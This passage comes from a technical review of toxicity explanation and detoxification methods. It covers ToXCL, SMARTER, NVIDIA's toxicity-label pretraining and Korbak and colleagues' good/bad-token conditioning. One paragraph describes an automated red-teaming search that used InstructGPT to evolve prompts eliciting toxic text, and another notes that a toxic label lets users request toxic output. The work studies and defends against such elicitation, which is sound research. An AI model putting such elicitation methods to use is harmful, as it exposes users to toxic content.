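| Flan-T5, label and explanation as one text | 65.56 | 56.58 | 69.84 | 88.37 | 45.98 | 85.07 |
| With target groups | 70.13 | 65.77 | 75.18 | 88.72 | 47.05 | 85.25 |
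| With a separate classifier | 73.67 | 62.15 | 63.94 | 89.19 | 45.88 | 84.96 |
| With classifier and target groups | 75.77 | 64.99 | 72.11 | 89.60 | 47.24 | 85.34 |
| With classifier, target groups and teacher | 78.19 | 66.49 | 72.14 | 90.08 | 47.85 | 85.58 |
| ToXCL (all of these and the decoding rule) | 78.19 | 68.11 | 77.38 | 90.08 | 49.03 | 86.09 |

On LatentHatred, the separate classifier raised detection F1 by 8 points but lowered BERTScore by 6, probably because a model that writes its label first can use that label when it writes the explanation. With a separate classifier, the decoder doesn't receive the label, so its output can contradict it. The decoding rule prevents these contradictions, and BERTScore rises by 5 points.

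Target groups helped Flan-T5 on both datasets, but on LatentHatred they lowered GPT-2's detection F1 from 76.4 to 58.1. Hoang and colleagues still describe the improvement as general.

Hoang and colleagues' scoring method inflates the explanation scores. A post scores 100 if neither the system nor the human annotators gave an explanation, and 0 if only one of them gave one. The usual measures apply only when both did. A system that always outputs "None" would therefore score 67.9 on LatentHatred and 50.7 on SBIC, on every measure. ToXCL's BLEU scores are 68.1 and 49.0, about the same as that system's, though it is well ahead on BERTScore. Under this scoring, the decoding rule can also raise the results without improving any explanation the system writes.

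Human ratings are better evidence that the explanations improved. Five native English speakers rated explanations of 150 posts from each dataset on a three-point scale. ToXCL averaged 2.56 for correctness, compared with 2.35 for Flan-T5 when it generated the label and explanation together. All the posts needed an explanation, though, so the ratings don't show how often ToXCL labels harmless posts as toxic.

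ToXCL can write a wrong explanation even when its label is right. For a tweet insinuating that black men rape white women, it wrote that white men are rapists. Hoang and colleagues list this as a case where the system may be more accurate than the human annotator, but the explanation reverses the tweet's meaning.

### What a hard label does to errors

ToXCL detected toxicity on LatentHatred with 81.5% accuracy and an F1 of 78.2. Together with the number of toxic and non-toxic posts, these figures imply that the classifier missed about 425 of the 1,254 toxic posts (34%) and flagged about 300 of the 2,658 non-toxic ones (11%). Under the decoding rule, the missed posts get no explanation, and the wrongly flagged posts get an explanation of a stereotype that the annotators didn't find.

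If the classifier gives the invented post about refugees, "They always find the money for phones, don't they?", a score of 0.49, a moderator sees no explanation, even if the decoder would have written a good one. At 0.51, the moderator sees "refugees are not really poor", in the same confident wording as at 0.99. If the classifier is well calibrated, posts scored 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equally likely to be toxic, but the system labels the first non-toxic and the second toxic.

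Some of the missed posts depend on coded language or irony. ToXCL gave no explanation for a "#noamnesty" tweet opposing immigration plans, or for "bruh i love white people too how do i join". Hoang and colleagues warn that readers may take a missing explanation as a sign that a post is harmless. They suggest explaining every post, as *BiasX* does, but their datasets have no explanations for non-toxic posts.

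Unneeded explanations are also risky, because people tend to believe them. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,400 people to rate tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Tweets that the original annotators had considered normal averaged 3.16 with no explanation and 3.64 with an explanation of why they were hateful. Explanations of why a tweet was not hateful lowered the average for hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57. When people saw both explanations side by side, the averages barely changed.

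Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of tweets. That figure is probably too high, because different people rated the tweets in each round and some verdicts would have changed by chance. The shifts in the averages are clearer evidence that an explanation makes a mistaken flag more persuasive.

### Naming the target group

Toxic or non-toxic is a poor guide to what an explanation should contain. The target group is much more useful, as Huang, Kwak and An (2023) found in *Chain of Explanation*. They trained several models on LatentHatred's implicitly hateful tweets, adding three things to each tweet in ordinary words. These were the line "Is the text hateful? Yes", the name of the target group, and guiding phrases such as "It is hateful because:". They then removed each addition in turn. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, changed as follows for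 BART, their best model:

| What BART receives | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 43.2 |
| The tweet and all three additions | 61.8 |
| All except "Is the text hateful? Yes" | 61.9 |
| All except the guiding phrases | 59.6 |
| All except the target group | 45.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 44.0 to 62.3, but no BLEU-1 score in its detailed results is above 61.9.)

The hatefulness label made no difference because it was the same for every tweet. The target group label, which varies, accounts for nearly all of the gain. Both labels were in ordinary words, so their effects differ because of the information they carry, not their format. Format may still matter, since Huang and colleagues didn't try giving the groups as special tokens. But a developer would probably gain more from making an uninformative label more informative than from encoding it better.

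The gain is a best case, because human annotators supplied the target groups, which again reveal part of the answer, while ToXCL has to guess them. BLEU-1 was also only weakly correlated (0.31) with how informative human raters found the explanations.

Giving a model additional text can improve its explanations but make its labels worse. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model relevant passages from Wikipedia, slang dictionaries and feminist books. Two of the researchers compared the explanations without knowing which system wrote them. In both English and Italian, they preferred the explanations based on the passages. But on English posts from SBIC and LatentHatred, passages from feminist books reduced the share of misogynistic posts the model detected from 96.6% to 72.3%.

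In a system like ToXCL, more than a quarter of those posts would then get no explanation, even if the explanations themselves had improved. ToXCL gives its classifier and decoder the same input. If a developer added background knowledge, giving it only to the decoder might be safer.

### SMARTER: the explanation comes first

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) uses one language model to explain and label posts, reversing ToXCL's order. The prompt contains the post and a definition of each label. The model writes an explanation, then the label that the explanation supports, such as Hate, Offensive or Normal. Because the label comes second, it can't prevent an explanation from being written, so harmless posts get one too.

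SMARTER's training method needs few human labels. The model first learns from up to 256 examples per label. It then writes explanations for each post's correct label and for the wrong ones, and further training teaches it to prefer the explanation for the correct label. On HateXplain, this second step raised a Llama model's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.64, still below the 0.72 the same model scored when trained on all the data to give only a label. On LatentHatred, SMARTER scored higher than the label-only model, 0.69 to 0.62.

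This method works because the model can write a plausible explanation for any label, including a wrong one, which is also a reason for caution. Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate SMARTER's explanations, and it classified more than 96% of them as supporting the label that followed. Many of the labels were wrong, so many explanations supported a wrong label. The Llama model also sometimes contradicted itself, describing a post as offensive in its explanation and then labelling it Normal.

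SMARTER has no outside classifier or numerical threshold, so its boundary between Normal and Offensive depends on the definitions in the prompt and on what the model learned in training. A developer can't move that boundary by changing a number, and it may be far from where people would put it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million news comments using the same question and definitions as human raters. The model flagged 22% of the comments, while the raters' majority verdict was toxic for only 7.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, flagged 57% with a threshold of one half on its probability of a toxic answer.

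If a model writes the label first, a developer can still apply a threshold to the model's probabilities. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a safety model whose first token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The system rescales the probabilities of these two words to add up to 1, then flags the text if the rescaled probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the chosen setting.

Adjusting the threshold works less well when the model writes an explanation before the label, because the explanation has largely settled the label by then. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a moderation model that reasons before its verdict were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change almost no labels. A model that gave only a label had well-calibrated scores, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.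 SMARTER's label probabilities are probably extreme too, though Nghiem and colleagues didn't measure them. A developer who wants both explanations and an adjustable threshold should have the model write the label first, or keep a separate classifier as ToXCL does.

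## NVIDIA's pretraining experiment: words, binned scores and raw scores

In Tox-BART, raw scores entered the model by a different route from the tokens, so a developer can learn little from their failure. NVIDIA researchers Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared binned and raw scores more directly in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on text that sometimes began with a toxicity label, which was a sentence, one of two fixed numbers (a binned score), or the classifier's actual score to two decimals. The two fixed numbers reduced toxicity far more than the actual scores did. This is the most direct evidence that binned scores work better than raw ones, but it comes from a short paragraph about one small model, and the figures in that paragraph don't match the paper's tables.

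### Two thresholds with an unlabelled middle

The training corpus has 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets, mostly web pages, with some books, news, code and scientific text. Prabhumoye and colleagues cut it into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API. They then applied two thresholds:

| Perspective score | Share of samples | Label placed before the sample |
|---|---|---|
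| Below 0.1 | 34.6% | Non-toxic label, on half or 90% of these samples |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 61.3% | None |
| 0.5 or above | 4.1% | Toxic label, on 90% of these samples |

They give no reason for choosing 0.1 and 0.5, and they didn't try other thresholds for the labels. But unlike ToXCL's single threshold, the gap between the two keeps nearly equal scores from getting opposite labels. The classifier would have to be wrong by about 0.4 to give a toxic text the non-toxic label.

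The low threshold also means that the non-toxic label covers only samples from the least toxic third of the corpus, while Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic token probably covered nearly every document.

Toxicity scores also vary by genre. In BookCorpus2, a collection of books, 18% of samples score 0.5 or more, compared with 0.1% in NIH ExPorter, which describes medical research projects. Asking the model for non-toxic text may therefore also make it slightly less likely to write fiction.

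Throughout training, NVIDIA left some clean and some toxic samples unlabelled, so that the model also learned from such text in its usual form. There is some evidence that this matters. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with information about each text placed in front of it. Given a short prompt without that information, these models were worse at inferring the text's hidden properties than models trained without it. With longer prompts, the difference disappeared. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes a different remedy, putting the source's web address before each document for most of training and removing it near the end.

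The scores may describe only a small part of each sample. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored samples instead of whole documents because a document's score can be a poor guide to its parts. When they checked ten documents, one scored 0.09 as a whole but averaged 0.21 when divided into pieces of 2,000 characters. The difference may arise because Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, though it accepted up to 20 kilobytes. Talas and Hutchings report this limit in *Hacker's Paradise*, having found it while studying song lyrics on a hacking forum. Dividing a document would then give the classifier several new openings to score, which could change the average a great deal.

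A sample of 2,000 tokens has roughly 10,000 characters. If Perspective already had this bug when NVIDIA scored the corpus, each label is based on only about the first 5% of its sample. This may have done little harm in the toxicity test, where the model writes at most 20 tokens after a short prompt. Korbak and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling every sentence.

### Three ways to write the label

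The versions of the experiment differ in what the label looks like. Here is what each would put before a sample scored 0.03 and one scored 0.82:

| Version | Score of 0.03 | Score of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| INST | "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" | "This is a toxic post. Post:" |
| MEDA | "toxicity: 0.1" | "toxicity: 0.5" |
| MEDA-R | "toxicity: 0.03" | "toxicity: 0.82" |

INST, short for instruction augmentation, uses a phrasing picked at random from several. Some are commands, such as one to complete the text "in a respectable manner".

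MEDA stands for meta-data augmentation. The paper's abstract describes it as adding the raw toxicity score, but MEDA only ever adds one of two numbers, which gives the model the same information as a yes-or-no label. The numbers are also inaccurate, since every sample labelled 0.1 scored below 0.1, and a sample scoring 0.82 is labelled 0.5.

Comparing MEDA with INST therefore tests digits against words. Only the comparison between MEDA and MEDA-R tests binned scores against raw ones.

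### Toxicity with and without the label

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the models on every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, first alone and then with the non-toxic label in front. One prompt mentions an assertion about "all African-Americans" and then breaks off. The ordinary model continued with a claim that they are lazy. With the label, the MEDA model wrote that they faced discrimination, and the INST model wrote about equal treatment in voting rights.

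These results are for models with 357 million parameters, trained on 96 million samples. The "Filtered" model was trained only on samples scoring below 0.5.

| Model | Toxicity probability, no label | With non-toxic label | Expected maximum toxicity, no label | With non-toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.36 | – | 0.44 | – |
| Filtered | 0.29 | – | 0.40 | – |
| MEDA | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
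| INST | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

With the label, toxicity probability was half the baseline for MEDA and less than half for INST. Gehman and colleagues' tokens had lowered it only slightly. One likely reason for the larger effect is that NVIDIA's label was narrower. Another is that NVIDIA's models had more training with their labels, which appeared in tens of millions of samples from the start of pretraining, whereas Gehman and colleagues added their tokens only after pretraining. No experiment has tested these two causes separately.

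Toxicity also fell a little when the prompt had no label. Most toxic samples carried the toxic label in training, so only about 0.6% of the unlabelled samples were toxic, compared with 4.1% of the whole corpus. A model given an unlabelled prompt therefore produces text like those somewhat cleaner samples.

Perspective both labelled the training data and graded the output, which was also a weakness of Gehman and colleagues' experiment. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend relying on it by citing earlier work that found a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and human judgments. But Perspective often misses implicit hate, so it probably labelled some veiled insults in the training data as non-toxic. If the model learned to write similar insults, Perspective would probably miss those too.

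### How much of the text carries a label

The main results seem to show that words work better than digits, and Prabhumoye and colleagues call INST their best strategy. But INST labelled 90% of the samples scoring below 0.1, while MEDA labelled only half of them. The paper's additional experiments make a fairer comparison possible. These are the toxicity probabilities for the same small model when the prompt had the non-toxic label:

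| Share of samples below 0.1 that carried the label | MEDA (digits) | INST (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

When the same share of text is labelled, neither format is consistently better. MEDA improved from 0.18 to 0.14 when more text carried the label, matching INST. So most of INST's apparent advantage came from labelling more text.

At a 50% share, words and digits can also be compared in three other settings, which use more training data, a larger model of 1.3 billion parameters, or both. Words did better in three of the four settings and digits in one, never by more than 0.02. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Prabhumoye and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, and some of the figures are unexpected. For instance, with 11% labelling, training on 150 million samples instead of 96 million raised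 INST's toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.25, although the model had seen more labels.

BART had already learned ordinary words before Yadav and colleagues' experiments, whereas a model trained from scratch starts without that advantage. It learns about the word "toxic" from the rest of the corpus, but with millions of labelled samples, it can apparently learn what a pair of arbitrary numbers means just as well.

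The share mattered less for the larger model. With 1.3 billion parameters and 96 million samples, the INST model had a toxicity probability of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.15 at the three shares. A developer training a large model might need to label only a small part of the clean text.

Prabhumoye and colleagues still consider 50% the best share for MEDA, because they judge each model by its average change over twelve measures. At 90%, accuracy on standard language tasks was 47.0%, compared with 47.5% for the ordinary model, and bias detection fell by 6%. In the bias detection test, the model is given 32 example posts and then answers questions about a new one, such as whether it is offensive or lewd. The score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random offensive post above a random inoffensive one, so guessing would score 50%.

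The ordinary model scored 50.6% on bias detection and the MEDA model with 90% labelling scored 47.6%. Neither could do the task, so the difference is almost no evidence about whether labelling more text hurts performance. For lowering toxicity, 90% looks like the better choice.

### Labels compared with filtering

When the prompt had no label, filtering the training data reduced toxicity more than adding either kind of label. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced every sample scoring 0.5 or more with a non-toxic one, to keep the amount of training data the same. Toxicity probability fell to 0.29, compared with 0.31 for MEDA and 0.33 for INST. A stricter threshold of 0.4, which replaced about 8% of the samples, lowered it to 0.25, and a threshold of 0.35 lowered it to 0.23.

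None of these filters came close to the 0.15 that INST reached with the label. So labelling is the better choice if a developer can put a label before every prompt, and filtering is better otherwise. The two could also work together, but the experiment didn't test a model with both.

Labels also carry a risk that filtering avoids, because anyone who can write the label can use it to request toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise against such use, but nobody could enforce that advice if the model's weights were public.

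In a separate test, the researchers removed whole documents that scored above 0.5. This lowered toxicity probability by only 4.6%, compared with 16% for replacing individual samples in a model of the same size. They credit the difference to scoring samples instead of documents. But the comparison doesn't show how much that mattered, because removing documents also left the model with less training data and affected only 2.5% of the documents, while the other filter replaced 4.1% of the samples.

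### Effects on other abilities

The labels had little effect on the models' other abilities. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the models on five standard tests of language understanding and common sense, with no label in the prompt. The small model's average accuracy was 47.5% after ordinary training, 48.1% with MEDA and 47.9% with INST. The larger models trained on 150 million samples did slightly worse with labels, averaging 53.9% with MEDA and 53.7% with INST, compared with 54.4% after ordinary training.

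They also checked whether putting the non-toxic label before a prompt harms ordinary writing. They used the E2E dataset, where a model turns a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. INST's ROUGE-L score was 28.9 without the label and 29.8 with it, compared with 27.6 for the ordinary model. With more training data, INST scored 29.7 with or without the label, below the ordinary model's 30.8. The label seems harmless here, and the other differences are too small and inconsistent to show whether training with labels helps or hurts.

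The largest model had 8.3 billion parameters, and its results were the best:

| Model with 8.3 billion parameters | Toxicity probability | Accuracy on standard tasks | Bias detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 64.9% | 54.7% |
| Filtered | 0.28 | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| INST, no label in the prompt | 0.30 | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| INST, non-toxic label in the prompt | 0.11 | – | – |

At this size, the models trained on filtered or labelled data could finally detect bias somewhat better than chance. Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to harm this ability, and they suggest that labels help by showing the model examples of both toxic and non-toxic text. But the filtered model was trained without any samples that Perspective rated toxic and did almost as well as INST, so the toxic label probably wasn't essential to the improvement.

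Prabhumoye and colleagues also compare INST with results from earlier papers. SGEAT, which fine-tunes a model on non-toxic, model-generated text, lowered toxicity probability by 38%, while INST lowered it by 60% in a model of the same size. DExperts, which adjusts word probabilities during decoding, lowered toxicity probability more than INST did (69.5% compared with 63.5%) but also lowered accuracy on standard tasks by 15%.

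These comparisons are less reliable than those within the experiment, because they may mix versions of Perspective. Rescoring the models in HELM, a public benchmark, with a newer version changed their ranking, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). Using percentage reductions, as Prabhumoye and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem.

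### Binned scores against raw scores

MEDA-R is the version that used the classifier's actual scores. It appears to have labelled the same ranges as MEDA, leaving the middle unlabelled, so the two versions should differ only in the precision of the number. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested it on the small model and report these reductions from the baseline:

| Version | Reduction in toxicity probability | Reduction in expected maximum toxicity |
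|---|---|---|
| MEDA (two fixed numbers) | 36% | 22% |
| MEDA-R (score to two decimals) | 7% | 5% |

The 36% doesn't match either result for MEDA in the paper's tables, where MEDA lowered toxicity probability by 13.2% without the label and by 49.8% with it. The 22% also differs from the reductions in both conditions, 5.9% and 24.0%. Prabhumoye and colleagues give the same figures, without explanation, in the version published at the EACL conference.

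The prompts probably had the label, since no MEDA model of this size came near a 36% reduction without it. A 7% reduction would be unremarkable without the label, because INST's reduction was only 6.8% in that condition. If the prompts did have the label, the figures might come from a different training run, a smaller set of prompts or another version of Perspective.

Even so, MEDA-R probably was worse. The gap between the two versions is 29 percentage points, and the unexpected changes elsewhere in the experiment are much smaller. For example, INST's reduction with 11% labelling fell by about 9 points when the small model trained on more data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MEDA-R was worse than of how much worse it was. Nobody will be able to repeat the test with the same classifier once Perspective closes.

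### Why the exact scores might have failed

One possible explanation is that exact scores make each label rarer. MEDA has one non-toxic label, "toxicity: 0.1", while MEDA-R spreads the same samples over ten labels, from 0.00 to 0.09. It spreads the toxic samples over about fifty, from 0.50 to 1.00.

But the non-toxic labels were probably not rare enough to explain the result. If MEDA-R labelled half of the clean samples, as MEDA did, about 16.6 million samples carried a non-toxic score, an average of 1.7 million for each of the ten labels. When INST labelled 11% of the clean samples, it had only about 3.7 million non-toxic labels, or about 1.2 million for each of its three phrasings, and it still lowered toxicity probability by 37%. The phrasings share some words, which makes them easier to learn, but scores such as 0.07 and 0.08 also share digits.

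The toxic scores were much rarer, averaging about 70,000 samples each, and the highest scores probably had far fewer. This might have weakened the contrast between toxic and non-toxic labels. But the model was never asked for toxic text in the test, so it mainly needed to learn what the low scores meant.

A more serious problem may be that a user of MEDA-R must pick an exact score when generating text, while MEDA has only one possible request for non-toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues don't report which score they picked. If they reused MEDA's "toxicity: 0.1", they requested a score that rarely or never appeared in MEDA-R's training data, because samples scoring 0.1 or slightly more had no label.

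Requesting a score as low as 0.01 could also fail to produce the least toxic output. In the check on ten documents, five scored below 0.1, all between 0.076 and 0.086. If the corpus is similar, clean text is mostly labelled 0.08, and a label of 0.01 may be rare or belong to unusual text such as tables or code.

The experiment also didn't test the main advantage of exact scores, which is finer control. A model that had learned the scale would generate less toxic text when given a score of 0.02 than 0.08, and more toxic text at 0.9 than at 0.6. Prabhumoye and colleagues report only one overall result for MEDA-R, so we can't tell whether it learned any of these distinctions.

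A later experiment with quality scores suggests that language models can learn from exact numbers. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A classifier had scored each page for educational value. They put the score before each page, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 for one model and on a finer scale of whole numbers from 25 to 50 for another. They then tested the models on nine standard tasks without giving them a score.

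| Quality score during training | Average accuracy, score before the page | Average accuracy, score after the page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Coarse (3 to 5) | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Fine (25 to 50) | 47.3% | 46.8% |

The fine scores helped when placed before the page, and the coarse ones didn't. The model with fine scores needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. This is the opposite of NVIDIA's result, but the two experiments measured different things. Fan and colleagues tested general ability and never asked a model to write a page of a given quality.

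It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the scores. When Fan and colleagues instead put the same five meaningless tokens before every page, accuracy rose to 47.1%, an increase most of the way to that from fine scores. Random facts had similarly improved BART's explanations on LatentHatred.

When the score comes after the page, the model must predict it, and the coarse version did better in this position. Fan and colleagues suspect that predicting an exact number took up capacity that the model could have used for other skills. But the model did learn to predict the two-digit scores accurately, so a language model of this size can learn which of 26 numbers belongs to which text. MEDA-R's poor result therefore doesn't show that exact scores are too hard to learn.

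## Korbak and colleagues: a good or bad token before every sentence

NVIDIA put at most one label on each sample of 2,000 tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) puts a "good" or "bad" token before nearly every sentence. With these tokens, the average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The threshold between good and bad was a score of 0.00056, about a thousandth of the usual 0.5, so most of the sentences marked bad were harmless. Korbak and colleagues also tried two methods that keep the raw score. Both did much worse, but they used the score to weight the training loss and didn't give it to the model as an input.

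### Labelling the training text

The model has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It starts from random weights and trains on 3.32 billion tokens, or 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and papers. A program splits each document into sentences, and a toxicity classifier called Detoxify scores each one. Detoxify was trained on Borkan and colleagues' rated comments, as Tox-BART's classifier was. Those comments are mostly short, so Korbak and colleagues gave Detoxify sentences instead of whole documents.

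Suppose a document reads "The museum opens at nine. Only an idiot would pay to get in." If the first sentence scores 0.0005 and the second 0.93, the model trains on the good token, the first sentence, the bad token and then the second sentence. It learns by ordinary next-token prediction over the whole sequence, including the labels, so it learns both what kind of sentence follows each label and which label is likely to come next.

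Korbak and colleagues report that labelling each sentence worked "substantially better" than labelling whole documents, but they give no figures for the comparison. One likely reason for the improvement is that a document's label can be wrong for many of its sentences, as when a long article is labelled toxic because of a single insult.

Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, whereas NVIDIA left most of its corpus without labels. Even this 1% made the model's output distribution slightly more like that of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, with almost no increase in toxicity. They suggest that a model trained only on labelled sentences handles ordinary, unlabelled text less well.

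### Generating text

To generate text, Korbak and colleagues give the model the marker that begins a new document, followed by the good token. From then on, they set the probability of both label tokens to zero, so the model can write only ordinary text.

Without this block, the model would probably often produce a bad token before its second sentence and then write a sentence to match, because most training sentences carried the bad token. Blocking only the bad token would also prevent this. Korbak and colleagues did that in a separate experiment on Python code, where they let the model write a good token before each line and deleted the tokens afterwards.

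With both tokens blocked, only the first sentence has a label. Each later sentence is like the unmarked 1% in training, and the model has to continue in the same style using only the earlier text and the one good token. The samples were at most 128 tokens long, or a few sentences, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of a single token lasts.

When a user supplies a prompt, the developer also has to decide where the token goes. In tests with hostile prompts, Korbak and colleagues put the good token before the prompt, so an insulting prompt was in effect marked good, a combination the training labels ruled out. They may have put the token after the prompt for RealToxicityPrompts. The configuration of *hungry_saha*, the toxicity model they released, turns on a setting called "prompt_before_control" for that test. They don't compare the two positions.

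### Toxicity and text quality

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0011 with the good token, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 from ordinary training. The reduction was similarly large for the worst of 25 samples, and toxicity was still falling when training ended. These scores can't be compared with NVIDIA's toxicity probabilities because those are a different measure from a different classifier. Like NVIDIA, Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training data and score the output.

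The researchers then searched for prompts that would make the models write toxic text. They started with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, to write more like the ones that had worked best. After ten rounds, the most effective prompt found for each model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and only 0.16 from the model with labels. Scores were still rising in the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found more effective prompts.

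To check that the model could still write normally, Korbak and colleagues measured its distance from GPT-3. They took 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 and averaged

log p_GPT-3(x) − log p_model(x)

over them. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give every text the same probability and grows as the smaller model finds GPT-3's writing more surprising. They put the good token before each text when testing the model with labels. The measure is slightly unfair to that model, because GPT-3 sometimes writes toxic text and a model asked for clean text should find it surprising.

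They compared the label tokens with four other ways of using Detoxify's scores:

- **Filtering** removes documents with a high average score.
- **Unlikelihood training** teaches the model to avoid the words of any sentence that scores above a threshold.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives toxic sentences less weight in the training loss.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same, but compares each score with a prediction.

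Of the five methods, the label tokens gave the lowest toxicity and the smallest distance from GPT-3. They also did well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which each model gets some further training. A model with random weights averages 53.4 on these tests.

| Training method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 |
| Good and bad tokens | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
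| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |

The difference between the first two rows is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Labels may still slightly lower scores on particular tests. On a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 77.9 to 76.2, a drop several times the variation between runs. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the model with labels was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

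Its samples were somewhat less varied, as measured by the entropy of their words. A model that imitates only the cleanest part of its training text can be expected to lose some variety. But the samples were not noticeably more repetitive, and Korbak and colleagues found no serious loss of diversity with any of the methods.

Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity, but it wasn't compared with labels on equal terms. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, one of the researchers explains that filtering kept the best 25% of documents, which the model then read four times. The good token covered a smaller share of the text and applied to single sentences. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this difference between documents and sentences "an unfortunate mismatch". The experiment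 therefore doesn't show whether labels would beat an equally strict filter that worked on sentences.

### A threshold of 0.00056

The threshold in the paper is inconsistent with its reward formula. Korbak and colleagues define a sentence's reward R as minus its toxicity score, and they give the good token to sentences with R ≥ t, listing t as 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. But R is never above zero, so every sentence would get the bad token. Korbak repeats both the formula and the value in his thesis.

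The released code points to a simple sign error. Its README, in tomekkorbak's *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), describes the score for this task as the probability of toxicity itself, with no minus sign. The configuration of *hungry_saha* also has a threshold of 0.00056. A sentence is therefore almost certainly good if its toxicity score is at most 0.00056, which is the same as R ≥ −0.00056. The results fit this reading, since the good token produced clean text. (The configuration names the tokens "aligned" and "misaligned" instead of good and bad, which makes no difference to the model.)

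In the LessWrong comments, the researcher says they tended to use the good token for only "about 5% safest sentences" and the bad token for the other 95%. That was their usual practice, and the exact share for the toxicity model might differ. A test model on the same data, kejian's *cpsc-debug*, provides some evidence that the share was small. It has four labels instead of two, with cuts at about 0.00060, 0.00066, 0.00090 and 0.9992. These look like the boundaries of four equal groups, although the configuration doesn't identify them that way. If they are, a quarter of all sentences score below 0.00060, so a threshold of 0.00056 would mark fewer than a quarter as good.

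Three quarters of the sentences would then score below 0.0009, so most good and bad sentences differ by a few ten-thousandths. Differences this small can hardly reflect human votes. A score of 0.00056, read as a share of raters, means that about one person in 1,800 would object, but most comments in Detoxify's training data had only 3 to 10 raters. That data could not distinguish one objection in 1,800 from one in 1,400. Scores this low may still rank sentences usefully, but their absolute values mean very little.

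Text marked with the bad token is also much less toxic than the name suggests. If 95% of sentences carry the token, removing the other 5% can raise the average toxicity by only about a twentieth, for example from 0.0141 to 0.0148. A model given the bad token should therefore write something close to ordinary web text. The researcher reports that such models do tend to write toxic text, but gives no figures and adds that bad is "not bad all the time".

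These labels are almost the reverse of Gehman and colleagues', where the non-toxic token probably covered nearly every document. Here the bad token is uninformative, and the good token marks a small, unusually clean group of sentences, which gives the model more to learn from.

The model's average toxicity of 0.0011 is still about twice the threshold of 0.00056, but a few bad samples can cause this. If one sample in 2,000 scored close to 1, it would add about 0.0005 to the average. The typical sample may well score below the threshold.

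Unlike NVIDIA, Korbak and colleagues chose their threshold by experiment. They trained models with several thresholds and picked one that gave both low toxicity and a small distance from GPT-3. They plot these two measures for each threshold, using brighter points for stricter thresholds, but the paper has no table of the threshold values.

In the conference version of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the toxicity axis of this plot runs from about 0.003 to 0.006 for the label tokens. Changing the threshold therefore changed toxicity by roughly a factor of two, much less than the thirteenfold difference between labels and ordinary training. But all these values are well above the 0.0011 of the main result, so the ablation may have used shorter training runs or other settings. The ablation provides reasonable evidence that several thresholds work but only weak evidence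 that 0.00056 is the best.

### Raw scores as weights on the loss

The two regression methods have no threshold. In ordinary training, every sentence counts equally towards the loss. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is again minus the toxicity score and β controls how sharply the weight falls. Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 for toxicity. The table compares the resulting weights with the labels, for some invented scores:

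| Toxicity score | Label | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Good | 0.9995 |
| 0.0007 | Bad | 0.9993 |
| 0.03 | Bad | 0.97 |
| 0.62 | Bad | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | Bad | 0.39 |

The first two sentences get opposite labels but nearly the same weight. Even the most toxic sentence possible gets 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one, so the model still learns to imitate it.

A short calculation suggests how much this limits the method. Korbak describes conditional training as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the model learns

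p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x).

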